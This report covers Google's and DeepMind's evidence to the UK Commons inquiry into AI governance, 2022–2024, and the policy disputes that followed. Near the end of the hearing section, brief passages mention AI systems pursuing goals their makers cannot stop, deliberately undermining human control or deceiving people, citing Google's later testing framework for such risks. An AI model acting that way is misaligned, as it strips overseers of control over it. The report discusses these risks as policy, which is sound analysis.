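# Google's Evidence to the House of Commons Inquiry into the Governance of AI, 2022–2024

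## The inquiry and Google's written submission

Between October 2022 and May 2024, a committee of the House of Commons, the elected chamber of the UK Parliament, examined how the UK should govern artificial intelligence (AI). Google sent the committee a written submission. DeepMind, a London AI laboratory with the same parent company, Alphabet, sent a separate one, and a Google director answered the committee's questions in person in February 2023. The committee published an interim report in August 2023 and a final report in May 2024. Two disputes recur in these documents and were still unresolved in December 2026: whether the UK needs an AI-specific law, and whether government should test the most powerful models before companies release them.

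### Select committees and written evidence

The House of Commons appoints a select committee to monitor each main government department. The Science and Technology Committee began this inquiry, and became the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in 2023, after the government created a department of that name. According to the committee's interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), its members examine the department's spending, administration and policy. The committee had eleven members from three parties at the time, and the Conservative MP Greg Clark chaired it.

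Standing Order No. 152, part of the House's rulebook, gives the committee power to send for persons, papers and records. Committees normally invite people and issue a formal summons only when someone refuses. They cannot punish a refusal themselves but can report it to the House, which may declare a contempt. A committee cannot change the law or oblige the government to adopt its recommendations, although the government owes it a reply, normally within two months.

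Submitting written evidence is voluntary. A committee publishes a call for views, anyone may answer, and the committee publishes the answers under reference numbers. Members use this evidence to choose witnesses, prepare questions and support the conclusions of their reports. A submission is also advocacy, since the sender chooses the subjects and writes without being questioned. Many senders adapt positions they already hold. BCS (2022), the professional body for computing, based its evidence to this inquiry on a response it had already given the government.

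### The inquiry's terms and the policy of the day

The committee launched the inquiry on 20 October 2022 to ask how AI affects different areas of society and the economy, whether and how the state should regulate AI and its different uses, and what Parliament should make of the government's own proposals. In Computer Weekly's *Parliamentary committee launches inquiry into AI governance*, Clark said the reason was concern about how well the existing regulatory system suited "a world of AI". The committee's early emphasis was on biased algorithms, the secrecy around automated decisions and how an ordinary person could challenge one. It also wanted comparisons with other countries, according to *House of Commons Science and Technology Committee launches inquiry*, the law firm Wiggin's notice of the call for evidence.

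By the summer of 2023 the committee had received more than 100 written submissions and heard 24 witnesses. UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, the inquiry's official page, lists reference numbers up to at least 133.

The proposals dated from July 2022, when the department then responsible for digital policy published what it called a pro-innovation framework for regulating AI. They followed from the National AI Strategy of September 2021, in which ministers had promised to consult on regulation. According to Computer Weekly, the department considered the existing rules unclear, overlapping and inconsistent, with gaps in what they covered. The department also criticised the European Union's draft AI Act, a single law covering AI across all sectors, as too coarse and therefore likely to slow innovation. Ministers promised a white paper, a formal statement of policy,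 by the end of 2022, so anyone who answered the committee's call on time was commenting on an outline.

### What Google wrote

The committee cited Google's submission, GAI0099, without a date, but Parliament's document numbers suggest that Google met the deadline of 25 November 2022. The submission is document 113874, close to DeepMind's (113876) and the other early submissions. A later submission from the Library and Archives Copyright Alliance, which comments on a decision of February 2023, is document 121779. If Google did meet the deadline, it wrote just before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November and about four months before the white paper appeared.

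The committee quoted the submission twice in its interim report. The two passages give only a limited view of the whole document. They show what Google wrote on whether to regulate and on the UK's role abroad, but not whom it wanted as the regulator or which systems and uses it wanted the rules to cover.

Google called AI "far too important not to regulate and too important not to regulate well". It thereby accepted regulation in general but reserved judgement on every particular rule, so a supporter and an opponent of an AI statute could both agree with the statement.

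"Too important not to regulate" was also a stock phrase. In a report on responsible AI, Google (2020) presented it as a point it had made before, and warned governments to avoid a one-size-fits-all approach and make rules proportionate to the risk. In an undated paper of recommendations, Google credited the idea to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and added that self-regulation was vital but insufficient. In its evidence to the committee, Google reduced the warning about bad rules to the single word "well".

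Google kept using the line after the inquiry. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote in *7 principles for getting AI regulation right* (2024) that the company had "long said" it, and he used the principles to try to explain what "well" required of American legislators. The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, called the seven principles "something of a mixed bag" in its *Statement on Google's AI Principles* (2024). It endorsed three: support for responsible innovation, a sound balance on copyright, and alignment between levels of government.

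In the second passage, on the UK's international role, Google supported the government's plans "to actively take a role in shaping global norms". A company that sells the same products in many countries has an interest in rules that match across borders, though the quotation does not show which norms Google had in mind. Researchers at Cambridge and Valencia made a fuller case to the same inquiry, arguing that the UK could influence the global discussion, keep high standards and act as a bridge between different regulatory systems.

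Google's closest statement from the period on how to regulate AI came in oral testimony in February 2023, when Jen Gennai, a Google director, favoured "a principles-based approach" that left room for innovation and still set guardrails.

### DeepMind on who should answer for harm

DeepMind made its submission, GAI0100, while it still ran separately from Google's own research teams. Google merged DeepMind with one of those teams, Google Brain, in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind. The passage that the committee quoted from the submission is about who is liable when an AI system does harm, and it is more specific than either of Google's passages.

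DeepMind argued that the law should spread responsibility along the supply chain according to "which aspect is most likely to lead to harm" and how far each actor can comply in practice, given the structure of the market and what that actor contributes.

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a general language model and sells access to it. A recruitment agency, the deployer, uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applications. A manager at a client firm uses the tool to fill a post.

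If the agency instructs the model to mark down career breaks and mothers fall to the bottom of the list, both considerations point to the agency, because the harm starts with its instruction and it can rewrite that instruction in an afternoon. If the agency's instructions are sound but the model has learned from its training data to rank foreign-sounding names lower, the fault lies in the model, and the developer is the one able to retrain it. If the ranking is fair and the agency has warned clients to use it only to decide whom to interview first, but the manager rejects everyone below tenth place unread, responsibility moves to the manager and the firm.

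The second version is harder than it looks because the agency could have found the bias by submitting the same application under different names, so it could comply with a duty to test but not with a duty to repair. If only a handful of companies sell such models, a small agency cannot insist on seeing their test results, which is a reason to put more of the duty on the developer. But a developer with thousands of customers can reply that it cannot foresee what each of them will build. Both arguments fit DeepMind's wording, which does not rank the two considerations and leaves open whether they should be applied through courts, regulators or contracts. If they are applied through contracts, the stronger party will usually write the terms.

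Other contributors accepted that several actors share responsibility but drew different conclusions. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, wanted obligations on developers, on providers (including intermediaries) and on end users when a system goes into use. The Trades Union Congress warned that when different actors shape a system during development, procurement and application, it becomes hard to identify who is responsible for discrimination. This is the main practical objection to DeepMind's scheme, because a rejected applicant sees only the rejection and would have to trace the supply chain to find out whom to blame.

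### The white paper and its five principles

The government published its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, on 29 March 2023. It chose to regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself, and gave regulators five principles to apply:

- Safety, security and robustness: systems should work reliably and withstand attack, and those who run them should manage the risks throughout a system's life.
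- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to learn when an organisation is using AI and, to a degree that suits the risk, how it reaches its results.
- Fairness: systems should not undermine legal rights or discriminate unlawfully.
- Accountability and governance: someone identifiable should oversee a system and answer for it.
- Contestability and redress: a person whom a decision harms should have a way to dispute it.

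The principles had no statutory force. Each regulator was to interpret them for its own field. For example, the Financial Conduct Authority would oversee a tool that assesses loan applications under financial rules, and the Information Commissioner's Office would oversee the tool's handling of personal data. A central government team would monitor the framework, assess risks across the economy, scan for new ones, support trials of new products, educate businesses and the public, and keep the UK's rules compatible with those of other countries. Ministers planned to issue the principles with initial guidance within six months, and expected key regulators to publish their own guidance within a year. A draft register of AI risks would take a year or more.

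Ministers expected to legislate "when parliamentary time allows" to give regulators a duty to have due regard to the principles. This would require regulators to take the principles into account, which is weaker than requiring companies to obey them. The government also conceded that some regulators had "limited capacity and access to AI expertise", a serious weakness in a scheme that relied almost entirely on regulators. The accountability principle left DeepMind's question open, because a regulator could require clear lines of responsibility without knowing whether the developer, the agency or the manager should be responsible.

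### What Google has said about UK regulation since

Google set out its view of UK regulation at greater length in September 2024, two months after a change of government. *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential* (2024) opens its passage on regulation with the familiar line, then gives specific recommendations. Google said the UK should regulate outcomes and keep its sector-led approach, which it called "a very helpful global blueprint". It noted that members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together four of the main regulators, had acknowledged that they already had the powers to deal with areas such as generative AI.

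In the paper, Google is most guarded about frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. It asked ministers to consider any new binding rules for frontier laboratories carefully, to avoid losing investment and talent, and to intervene "at points of actual harm, not blanket research inhibitors". It saw a chance for the UK to differentiate itself from the EU, but also asked for rules in line with international standards wherever possible. Google later outlined a more structured approach for the United States in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, which proposed a body, abbreviated to FARO, that could verify companies' security practices and incident plans before they release frontier models to the public.

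Copyright took up much of Google's later evidence to Parliament. In its 2024 paper, Google asked the UK to permit text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large bodies of material, for commercial as well as research purposes. Google (2025) pressed for a "reformed and balanced copyright framework" in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the new chair of the committee that had run the AI inquiry. In January 2026 Roxanne Carter, Google's global lead on intellectual property, took questions about copyright from the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2026).

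Google addressed regulation again on 21 January 2026, when Alexandria Walden, its global head of human rights, appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of both Houses. In the committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence*, whose heading misprints the year as 2025, Walden called the UK's context-based approach appropriate and agreed that it struck the right balance between innovation and human rights. Walden also explained what regulating AI well would involve. Lawmakers should first check that current law really has a gap, Walden said, because anything illegal without AI is also illegal with it. If tax advisers misuse AI, for example, the bodies that oversee them should write the guidance. Walden closed by recommending that regulation stay sector-specific and explicitly require respect for human rights, with the UN's guiding principles for business as the baseline.

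A week before the hearing, the chief constable of West Midlands Police had stepped down after the force relied on an account of a football match that never took place, produced by an AI system from one of Google's competitors. When Peter Swallow MP asked who should answer for such errors, Walden replied, much as DeepMind had in 2022, that responsibility should differ between actors according to the harm and who was more culpable. Walden added that it seemed unreasonable to hold a developer responsible when a user had written the prompts and spread the result in breach of the developer's rules. Baroness Kennedy asked twice why the companies that make the profit should not carry the responsibility, and Walden answered that it depended on how one defined the harm.

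In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights agreed that responsibility should rest with whoever is best able to prevent harm, but concluded that this was often the developer. It found that large technology companies had far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers with fewer resources and less chance of spotting the risks. The committee also rejected Google's advice on how to regulate AI. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel MP, called for new legislation covering the entire supply chain and a single AI regulator with powers of enforcement. The government had two months to reply, but the deadline passed without any commitments, according to *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* by the campaign group Privacy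 International.

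## Google's testimony of February 2023

MPs questioned Google in person on 22 February 2023. Jen Gennai, its director of responsible innovation, appeared beside Hugh Milward, who ran corporate and legal affairs at Microsoft UK, and Adrian Joseph, chief data and AI officer at the telecoms company BT. Joseph also sat on the AI Council, which advised the government. Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP, chaired the session in place of Greg Clark, who was busy with a bill elsewhere in Parliament. The questions to the panel are numbered Q97 to Q143 in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023).

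Gennai co-authored Google's AI Principles in 2017 and in 2018 founded the team that applies them, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. By the time of the hearing, that team was under pressure. Microsoft was building ChatGPT, then less than three months old, into its search engine, Bing, and Google had announced a rival chatbot, Bard, but had not yet released it to the public.

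### Testing, principles and internal review

Bell began by comparing AI with the early internet. Gennai replied that governance was further along than it had been then, because people had learned a lot about guardrails (Q98). She gave this as an opinion and offered no measure for it. An outsider could count the standards and company policies in force, but could not tell from the count whether they restrained anyone.

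At Q107 Bell asked what Gennai had seen "out in the wild" that concerned her. She described adversarial testing, in which staff take each of Google's principles and try to make a product breach it, but she named no incident. A tester checking for unfair bias might, for example, ask a chatbot to describe a good nurse and a good engineer and see whether it assumes the sex of each. Gennai said users continue this testing after release by finding failures, which Google then investigates. Milward had been more forthcoming at Q102, where he accepted that a journalist's strange conversation with the new Bing was concerning. Anyone can test a released product this way, but only Google can see what its internal tests found and whether a bad result ever delayed a launch.

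Two months later, Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reprinted a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. It reported that in March 2023 Gennai overruled members of her team who had judged Bard unready because it could cause harm. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who chose a limited experimental launch with extra safeguards. By her own account, reviewers could raise concerns but executives decided whether to launch, which she had not explained to the committee.

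Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, asked whether he should worry about AI products reaching China, which he called "a pretty appalling regime" (Q119), and whether Microsoft's products might help to repress the Uyghurs (Q120). Milward said Microsoft's licences restricted what customers could do and that the company had refused some uses. Gennai urged the UK to influence global standards through bodies such as the OECD, then said Google had adopted seven "aspirational" principles, such as being accountable to people, and had ruled out four kinds of application. Neither witness explained how a company would find out if a customer abroad broke its terms, and a company's own rules do not cover products that Chinese firms build themselves.

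The four exclusions were the firmest commitment Google gave at the hearing. An outsider could at least check the wording, which Google had published in 2018. The published wording was narrower than Gennai's summary.

| Subject | Google's text of 2018 | Gennai at Q120 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | No technology likely to cause overall harm; where there is a material risk, proceed only if benefits substantially outweigh it | Nothing that causes harm overall |
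| Weapons | No weapons, or other technology whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people | Nothing that weapons makers can use in a weapon or weapons system |
| Surveillance | No surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | Nothing that supports surveillance |
| Law and rights | Nothing whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights | Nothing that violates international norms or human rights |

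Software that helps police search street-camera footage supports surveillance, but its maker could argue that it violates no accepted norm. A weapons maker could build almost any image-recognition system into a drone, even though injuring people is not the system's principal purpose. Google had also written in 2018 that it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. Outsiders who had not seen the company's contracts could not easily tell whether it kept to even the narrower text.

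Dawn Butler, another Labour MP, asked at Q122 what the companies were doing to reduce risk. Gennai's reply, printed under Q124, named three areas. The first was training, in which Google teaches staff its principles and requires people in certain roles to take courses on ethics and governance. The second was her own central team, which reviews technology throughout its development. The team tests the data, the model and the output, using questions adapted to each case instead of a fixed checklist. She named the third area, "infrastructure and scale", but did not describe it.

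Staff accounts qualify these descriptions of internal practice. Insurance Journal reported that, according to two employees, ethics reviews of products and features were "almost entirely voluntary", except for Google Cloud's process and compulsory reviews of research papers and of AI research in sensitive areas such as biometrics and children. If they were right, many product teams could choose whether to use the central review. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of Google DeepMind and closer to its lobbying and policy staff, and that people inside the company feared for the team's independence.

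### Misinformation, model cards and bias

Butler next objected that generative AI can "spew out misinformation" because it predicts the next word without understanding the sentence. At Q125 Gennai largely agreed. She called hallucination, in which a system invents an answer to a harmless question, "an unsettled question at the moment", and said Google had hundreds of researchers working on it. Outsiders cannot easily verify that number, though they can measure a released chatbot's errors by asking it questions with known answers.

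Google's employees were already finding such errors. That same month, one of them wrote on an internal channel that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed the message. Gennai was candid about the defect but did not say how accurate a product had to be before Google would release it. Her general view, at Q106, was that only once a product reaches the real world does a company see how people will use it and what harm it may do.

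At Q126 Butler asked how Parliament could legislate to ensure enough care. In reply, Gennai described model cards. A model card is a short document that a developer issues with an AI model to explain what the model is for, how it performed in tests and where it is likely to fail. The card for a translation model might list the languages it covers, give a higher error rate for Welsh than for French, and warn against relying on it for medical instructions. A data card gives similar information about a dataset.

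Model cards are the easiest to check of the practices Gennai described, because anyone can see whether a card exists, when it appeared and what it omits. The timing of the card for a later model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was disputed. The test results in a card, however, usually come from the developer. Producing the cards also seems not to have been fully routine, since eight months before the hearing a Google manager, Tulsee Doshi, told Tech Brew (2022) that the company wanted the infrastructure to create them "more automatically".

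Gennai compared the cards to the nutrition label on a cereal box. Food companies are legally required to print those labels, so the comparison raises the point Butler was pressing. Gennai did not say whether AI developers should have a similar legal duty.

Gennai told Butler at Q127 that Google looks for bias in three stages. It looks first for groups missing from the training data (much online text is in English, for instance), then for differences in how the model treats groups, and finally for people whom the finished product serves badly. Civil rights and human rights groups help with the last stage. When Butler asked at Q128 whether bias would always remain, Gennai said it was "very hard to say that there will ever be fully fair products", but that constant monitoring should make them fairer than they would otherwise be.

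This was a reasonable answer, but it left out the fairness score a product needed to launch. Google scored products for their readiness to launch, and in December 2022 Gennai had told her team that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough on fairness, according to Insurance Journal. Products still had to reach 100% on child safety. An outsider would need the fairness figure, and the method behind it, to judge what Google meant by a fair product. Milward was no more specific when asked at Q133 whether Microsoft's testers were a diverse group, and said he did not know.

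At Q129, Butler objected more broadly that social media companies had promised to regulate themselves and it had not worked. Milward replied that the need was to regulate the use of AI "rather than the AI itself", which addresses what the rules should cover, not who should enforce them. Gennai did not respond, and the committee heard no reason to expect self-regulation to work better this time.

### Regulating uses or regulating the technology

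At Q135, Gennai asked for a principles-based approach with guardrails, and advised the government to hear from a wide range of people and plan for several possible futures. When Stephen Metcalfe MP invited her to make one request of the government at Q143, she again favoured principles and advised building on the work of international standards bodies instead of starting from scratch. Such a request contains little to verify. It is weak because Gennai did not say which guardrails should be compulsory or who should enforce them.

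Milward made the fullest case for regulating uses of AI rather than the technology itself. At Q120 he said the same facial recognition technology could find a cancer in a scan, a missing child, a military target or a citizen whom a repressive state wanted to detain. Restricting the technology would block all four uses, whereas Parliament could restrict uses so as to permit the search for the child and forbid the search for the citizen. He added that the UK cannot control how a Chinese laboratory develops a system but can control how anyone uses it in the UK.

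Finding a tumour takes image recognition, not facial recognition, so a law on facial recognition would not affect cancer scans. The missing child is a better example because the same tool serves both purposes in that case.

Katherine Fletcher MP tested the argument at Q138 by asking whether the same rules could suit a Model T Ford and a Bugatti. Milward thought they could. Gennai said at Q140 that the question should be what the car may do, not how it was built, and noted that privacy and discrimination law already applied to AI. She acknowledged that explainability and accountability needed separate thought because AI is more complex than ordinary code. The Independent's *Strong UK regulation of AI will protect the public, MPs told* attributed the focus on use to all three companies, though Joseph mainly argued for sector-by-sector regulation.

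The main difficulty is that some risks arise in a general model before anyone has chosen a use for it. A developer might train a language model that turns out to give expert help with making a pathogen. At that point the model has no customers and belongs to no sector, so a medical or financial regulator has nothing to examine. Anyone who stole the model would ignore the restrictions in its licence. A more ordinary fault, such as a bias learned in training, reaches every product that other companies build on the model. Each sector's regulator would then have to deal with the fault separately, and none could order the developer to fix the original model.

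Supporters of use-based rules can answer that a model on a server harms nobody, and that rules for general models force lawmakers to guess which abilities will be dangerous. This argument is reasonable for bias, which a bank or hospital can test for before using a product, but much weaker for theft or for a system that acts against its instructions while its developer is still testing it.

The witnesses' own evidence also supported regulating the development of AI as well as its use. Milward conceded at Q128 and Q141 that the design of an algorithm mattered as well as its use, and Gennai had said at Q120 that Google applied its principles during development, without waiting to see how people used the result. Milward also recommended Mary Warnock's work on human embryology as a model of lasting principles. After that work, Parliament passed a statute and created a licensing authority, which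 control both what researchers may do with embryos in the laboratory and how clinics apply the results.

At Q141 Fletcher asked about systems that might pursue a goal in ways their makers could not stop. Gennai said she did not share the concern, because people set an AI system's objective, choose its data and monitor it. Google later took the risk more seriously. Its February 2025 post *Responsible AI* announced an updated framework for testing its most advanced models, with stronger security against theft and a new section on an autonomous system "deliberately undermining human control". Google has also told the OECD that it assesses these models for abilities that could lead to severe misuse or to deception that undermines human control. The framework and the assessments both apply to general models, whatever their eventual use.

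### The 2025 revision of Google's AI Principles

The four exclusions that Gennai described to the committee lasted another two years. On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its principles and added a notice to the 2018 page directing readers to the new version. Google's *Our AI Principles* now has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and "collaborative progress, together". It contains no list of applications that Google will not pursue, so the specific exclusions for weapons and surveillance are gone. Google still promises to weigh benefits against foreseeable risks, and to use oversight and due diligence to align with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

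James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave the company's reasons in the February 2025 post. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that governments and international bodies had since published common frameworks. They also cited a global competition for AI leadership, and argued that democracies should lead and work with companies on AI that "supports national security". Google would still consider whether a project needed specially built technology or relied on general tools, and its terms of use would still prohibit illegal uses. Manyika and Hassabis did not mention the list they were removing. Fortune (2025) reported that when the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred the agency to the post.

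Google's reasons for withdrawing its 2018 list fit awkwardly with the argument that it and Microsoft had made to MPs. Both companies had told the committee that rules should apply to uses of the technology, and the list was a set of limits on uses. Developers of general-purpose technology do, however, find it harder to foresee every application. Google could withdraw the list without asking or informing anyone because its testimony had created no legal duty to keep it.

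Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) concluded that voluntary guidelines are no substitute for enforceable law, the conclusion Butler had been pressing for at Q129. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless", because Google had replaced a promise not to build certain things with a promise of due diligence. In Amnesty International's *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), the researcher Matt Mahmoudi called the decision a "dangerous precedent". A letter to Google published by US Senator Markey's office criticised the post's vague language.

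Google's staff had also lost a written commitment to hold the company to. In 2018 Google let a Pentagon contract, Project Maven, lapse after some employees resigned and thousands signed a petition, according to BBC's *Concern over Google ending ban on AI weapons*. In April 2026 hundreds of its AI researchers signed a letter against classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) reported that within days the Pentagon announced agreements with Google and six other companies to put their AI on classified networks, and DeepMind's UK employees asked the company to recognise two unions.

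Nolan (2026) judged in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that employees now had limited leverage. Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned after opposing the deal, wrote that Hassabis insisted the AI principles "haven't changed". Turner disputes this claim in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. It can be true only of the period since February 2025.

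## The August 2023 interim report and the call for an AI Bill

The committee published its interim report on 31 August 2023, six months after it questioned Google. The report opens with a bland paragraph on the need for trustworthy governance, then reveals that ChatGPT wrote it. The members wanted to show that AI was now everywhere but could not yet perfectly replace the usual way of doing things. They published before finishing the inquiry because the pace of AI development had made questions of regulation more pressing.

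### The twelve challenges

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee set out twelve challenges and told the government to address each of them, at home and in its dealings with other countries:

1. Bias: AI can reproduce prejudices that society rejects.
2. Privacy: it can identify people and use their information in ways the public does not want.
3. Misrepresentation: it can produce fake evidence of what someone said or did.
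4. Access to data: few organisations hold the huge datasets that the most powerful systems need.
5. Access to compute: few can afford the necessary computing power.
6. Black box: some systems cannot explain their results.
7. Open source: publishing code may help innovation, while keeping it private may concentrate market power but make harms easier to regulate.
8. Copyright: some systems use other people's work, and policy must establish and enforce the owners' rights.
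9. Liability: policy must settle whether developers or providers answer for harm that third parties do with their systems.
10. Employment: AI will disrupt jobs, and governments must plan for it.
11. International coordination: countries need to develop rules together.
12. Existential risk: if AI might threaten human life, governance must protect national security.

The committee did not rank the challenges, and it admitted that the best responses were not yet obvious. Several are disputed, including the black box challenge. The Oxford computer scientist Sir Nigel Shadbolt called it "a counsel of despair" to assume that future systems must be opaque. A group of doctors and researchers in Birmingham argued that much of medicine is already fairly opaque, and that explainability should not be an absolute requirement for a safe and effective treatment.

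The challenges on data and compute concerned Google's market position most directly. The Ada Lovelace Institute told the committee that certain developers led the field because they held large stores of data, and it proposed a law to give researchers access to that data. The committee did not quote a response from Google or DeepMind.

### How the committee used Google's evidence

The committee quoted Google or DeepMind by name five times, in four paragraphs.

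| Paragraph | Source | Subject | Purpose in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Gennai's testimony | AI's past ups and downs | Supports the point that AI is not new |
| 74 | DeepMind's submission | Liability along the supply chain | Shows a developer accepting shared responsibility |
| 95 | Gennai's testimony | A principles-based approach | Shows industry support for the government's approach |
| 95 | Google's submission | The importance of regulating well | Shows industry support for the government's approach |
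| 118 | Google's submission | The UK's role in global norms | Shows support for the government's international plans |

Two footnotes also cite the February hearing, at Q97 and Q103, without naming the speaker. The report draws less on Gennai than on the men who testified beside her. It uses evidence from Milward, of Microsoft, in six paragraphs and from Joseph, of BT, in four. One likely reason is that Milward took a clear position, calling the EU's approach to AI "a model of how not to do it". In her longest quotation, Gennai recalled that AI "got unpopular for a while" because people could not see which real problems it would help to solve, a historical point that any of the academics who testified could have made.

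Only DeepMind's quotation appears in the chapter on the twelve challenges. The committee wrote there that "developers" supported distributed liability, but DeepMind is the only developer it cited. The quotation is still useful because a company that stood to pay for some of the harm had accepted that responsibility should be shared, which leaves the question of how large each share should be. The committee did not adopt DeepMind's criteria for dividing responsibility, and left open whether developers should bear any liability at all.

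The interim report cites Google's statements about regulation in its chapters on government policy and international affairs, mainly as evidence that industry was not hostile. A committee about to recommend legislation could make some use of that, but the statements did not help it choose between specific rules.

### Evidence older than the policy

In paragraph 95 the committee presented Gennai's remark, a similar one from Milward and the line from Google's submission as "supportive sentiments from industry". Gennai and Milward testified five weeks before the government published the white paper, so they cannot have been assessing it. But a reader would naturally assume that all three statements were assessments of the white paper, because the preceding paragraph is about it.

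Google's submission almost certainly predates the white paper too, judging by its early document number. The government's own evidence has a later number, 113935, and came jointly from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy. Both names were dropped when the government reorganised the departments in February 2023. If the numbers follow the order of arrival, Google's submission reached Parliament before that reorganisation.

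Paragraph 118 has the same problem. The committee cited Google's support for the government's plans to shape global norms straight after describing the AI safety summit that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, was to host. Sunak announced the summit in June 2023, months after Google had written its evidence, so Google was endorsing an earlier and vaguer ambition.

The committee described Google's general preference accurately. In July 2022 ministers had outlined a system based on existing regulators, and they kept it in the white paper, so Google's support for principles still applied. But Google had not seen the final five principles, the plan for central support or the proposed legal duty on regulators, so its evidence cannot show that it supported any of them. The duty matters most because the committee wanted Parliament to enact it.

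Two witnesses who testified in May 2023, after the white paper was published, gave better evidence on it. Coran Darling, a lawyer at DLA Piper, thought the approach gave regulators flexibility. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute saw "a lot of advantages" in it but said the main difficulty would be putting the principles into practice.

### A bill to bind the regulators

The committee said that relying on existing regulators, the starting point Google favoured, was sensible "at least initially" because new ones take time to set up. It also thought the white paper was already at risk of falling behind the technology, and that the twelve challenges might require stronger central coordination.

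It therefore asked for a gap analysis, a review of whether each regulator had the resources and legal powers to apply the principles. A regulator can have enough resources but lack the powers it needs. If a tool ranks job applicants, for example, the Information Commissioner's Office can examine how it handles personal data and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can act on discrimination, but neither oversees recruitment as a whole. New powers might change that, but hiring more staff at either body would not.

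The committee also called for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the parliamentary session due to begin in November 2023. The bill would at least require regulators to have due regard to the white paper's principles, a duty ministers had already said they expected to introduce.

The committee argued for acting at once because this would be the last session before a general election. It estimated that a bill that missed the session could probably not become law until late 2025. By then the EU's AI Act might have become the general standard. A company selling in both markets would design its products once, to satisfy European law, and later British rules would have little influence on the design.

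The committee argued for a bill in the new session, but then asked the government to confirm whether it would legislate "in the next Parliament", meaning after the election. This was apparently a slip, and it weakened the request.

Although the committee called for an AI Bill, its position was fairly close to Google's. The minimum bill would have imposed a duty on regulators, not directly on Google, and regulators would still have applied broad principles in their own sectors. Gennai had asked for such an approach without saying whether it needed a statute. The committee disagreed more clearly with Sunak, who told select committee chairs in July 2023 that the government could probably do much of the work without legislation.

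### The warning about established firms

In its conclusion, the committee doubted that anyone could enforce the pause in AI development that some observers had called for. It said that policymakers could not responsibly ignore AI leaders who called new regulation essential. But it warned that firms which have "secured an advantageous position" sometimes use regulation to defend it against newcomers.

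The cost of complying with regulation can drive out smaller competitors. Suppose a law required every developer to buy an outside audit for £2 million. Alphabet could easily afford it, but a start-up with £5 million in the bank might give up. If Alphabet already commissioned such audits, the law would remove a competitor without making Alphabet's products any safer.

The committee named no company in its warning, but the warning arguably applies to Google. The committee described a market in which a few organisations control the data and computing power that advanced AI needs. Joseph had also told MPs that the big technology companies had been buying start-ups for ten or twenty years. Like the AI leaders the committee had in mind, Google was telling politicians that AI was too important to leave unregulated.

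On the other side, the word "essential" points to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. A few pages earlier, the committee had quoted him using it before a US Senate subcommittee. In the evidence the committee quoted, Google asked for no licence, audit or other costly requirement that might keep rivals out. Google was also the challenger in chatbots at the time, having released Bard months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Flexible principles seem unlikely to do much to keep competitors out, although a company with a large legal department can interpret vague rules more cheaply than a small company can.

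Altman is more likely to have prompted the warning, but it applies to any large company whose proposals would burden its rivals more than itself. Google's slogan doesn't show whether Google was such a company, because it contains no specific proposal. Despite the risk of self-interested proposals, the committee ended by urging ministers to move faster and to introduce whatever legislation proved necessary.

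### The government's refusal to rush

The King's Speech of November 2023, which set out the government's planned laws for the session, contained no AI bill. The government then replied formally to the committee on 16 November. According to Wiggin's *Governance of AI Report*, ministers agreed with all twelve challenges but did not want to rush to legislate before they understood the technology's capabilities and risks. They pointed instead to a new central team monitoring AI risks and to the AI Safety Institute, a government body set up that month to test advanced models.

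Greg Clark, the committee's chair, pursued the point with Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, on 13 December. He asked how a one-clause bill requiring regulators to have due regard to the government's own principles could stifle innovation (UK Parliament transcript, Q758). Donelan replied that it would be "very peculiar" to pass a bill on that alone. She said every country would have to legislate eventually, but a British law took about a year to pass and the next set of models would arrive within six months.

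Donelan's point about timing is a good argument against writing detailed rules for models that nobody has seen yet. It is much weaker against Clark's one-clause bill, because the principles already existed and did not depend on what the next models could do. Her stronger argument was that any AI bill should deal with other issues too. Parliamentary time is scarce, and a government that uses it on a minor bill may wait years for a chance to pass a major one.

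Donelan said her department had not done the gap analysis "as formally" as the committee wanted, and that any single analysis might be out of date within months. Sarah Munby, the department's most senior official, said staff were systematically questioning all the regulators about their skills and powers. She said most regulators already had the legal basis they needed and usually had to issue guidance. Data protection law, for example, already required fairness, so the Information Commissioner's Office needed to explain how to achieve it with AI.

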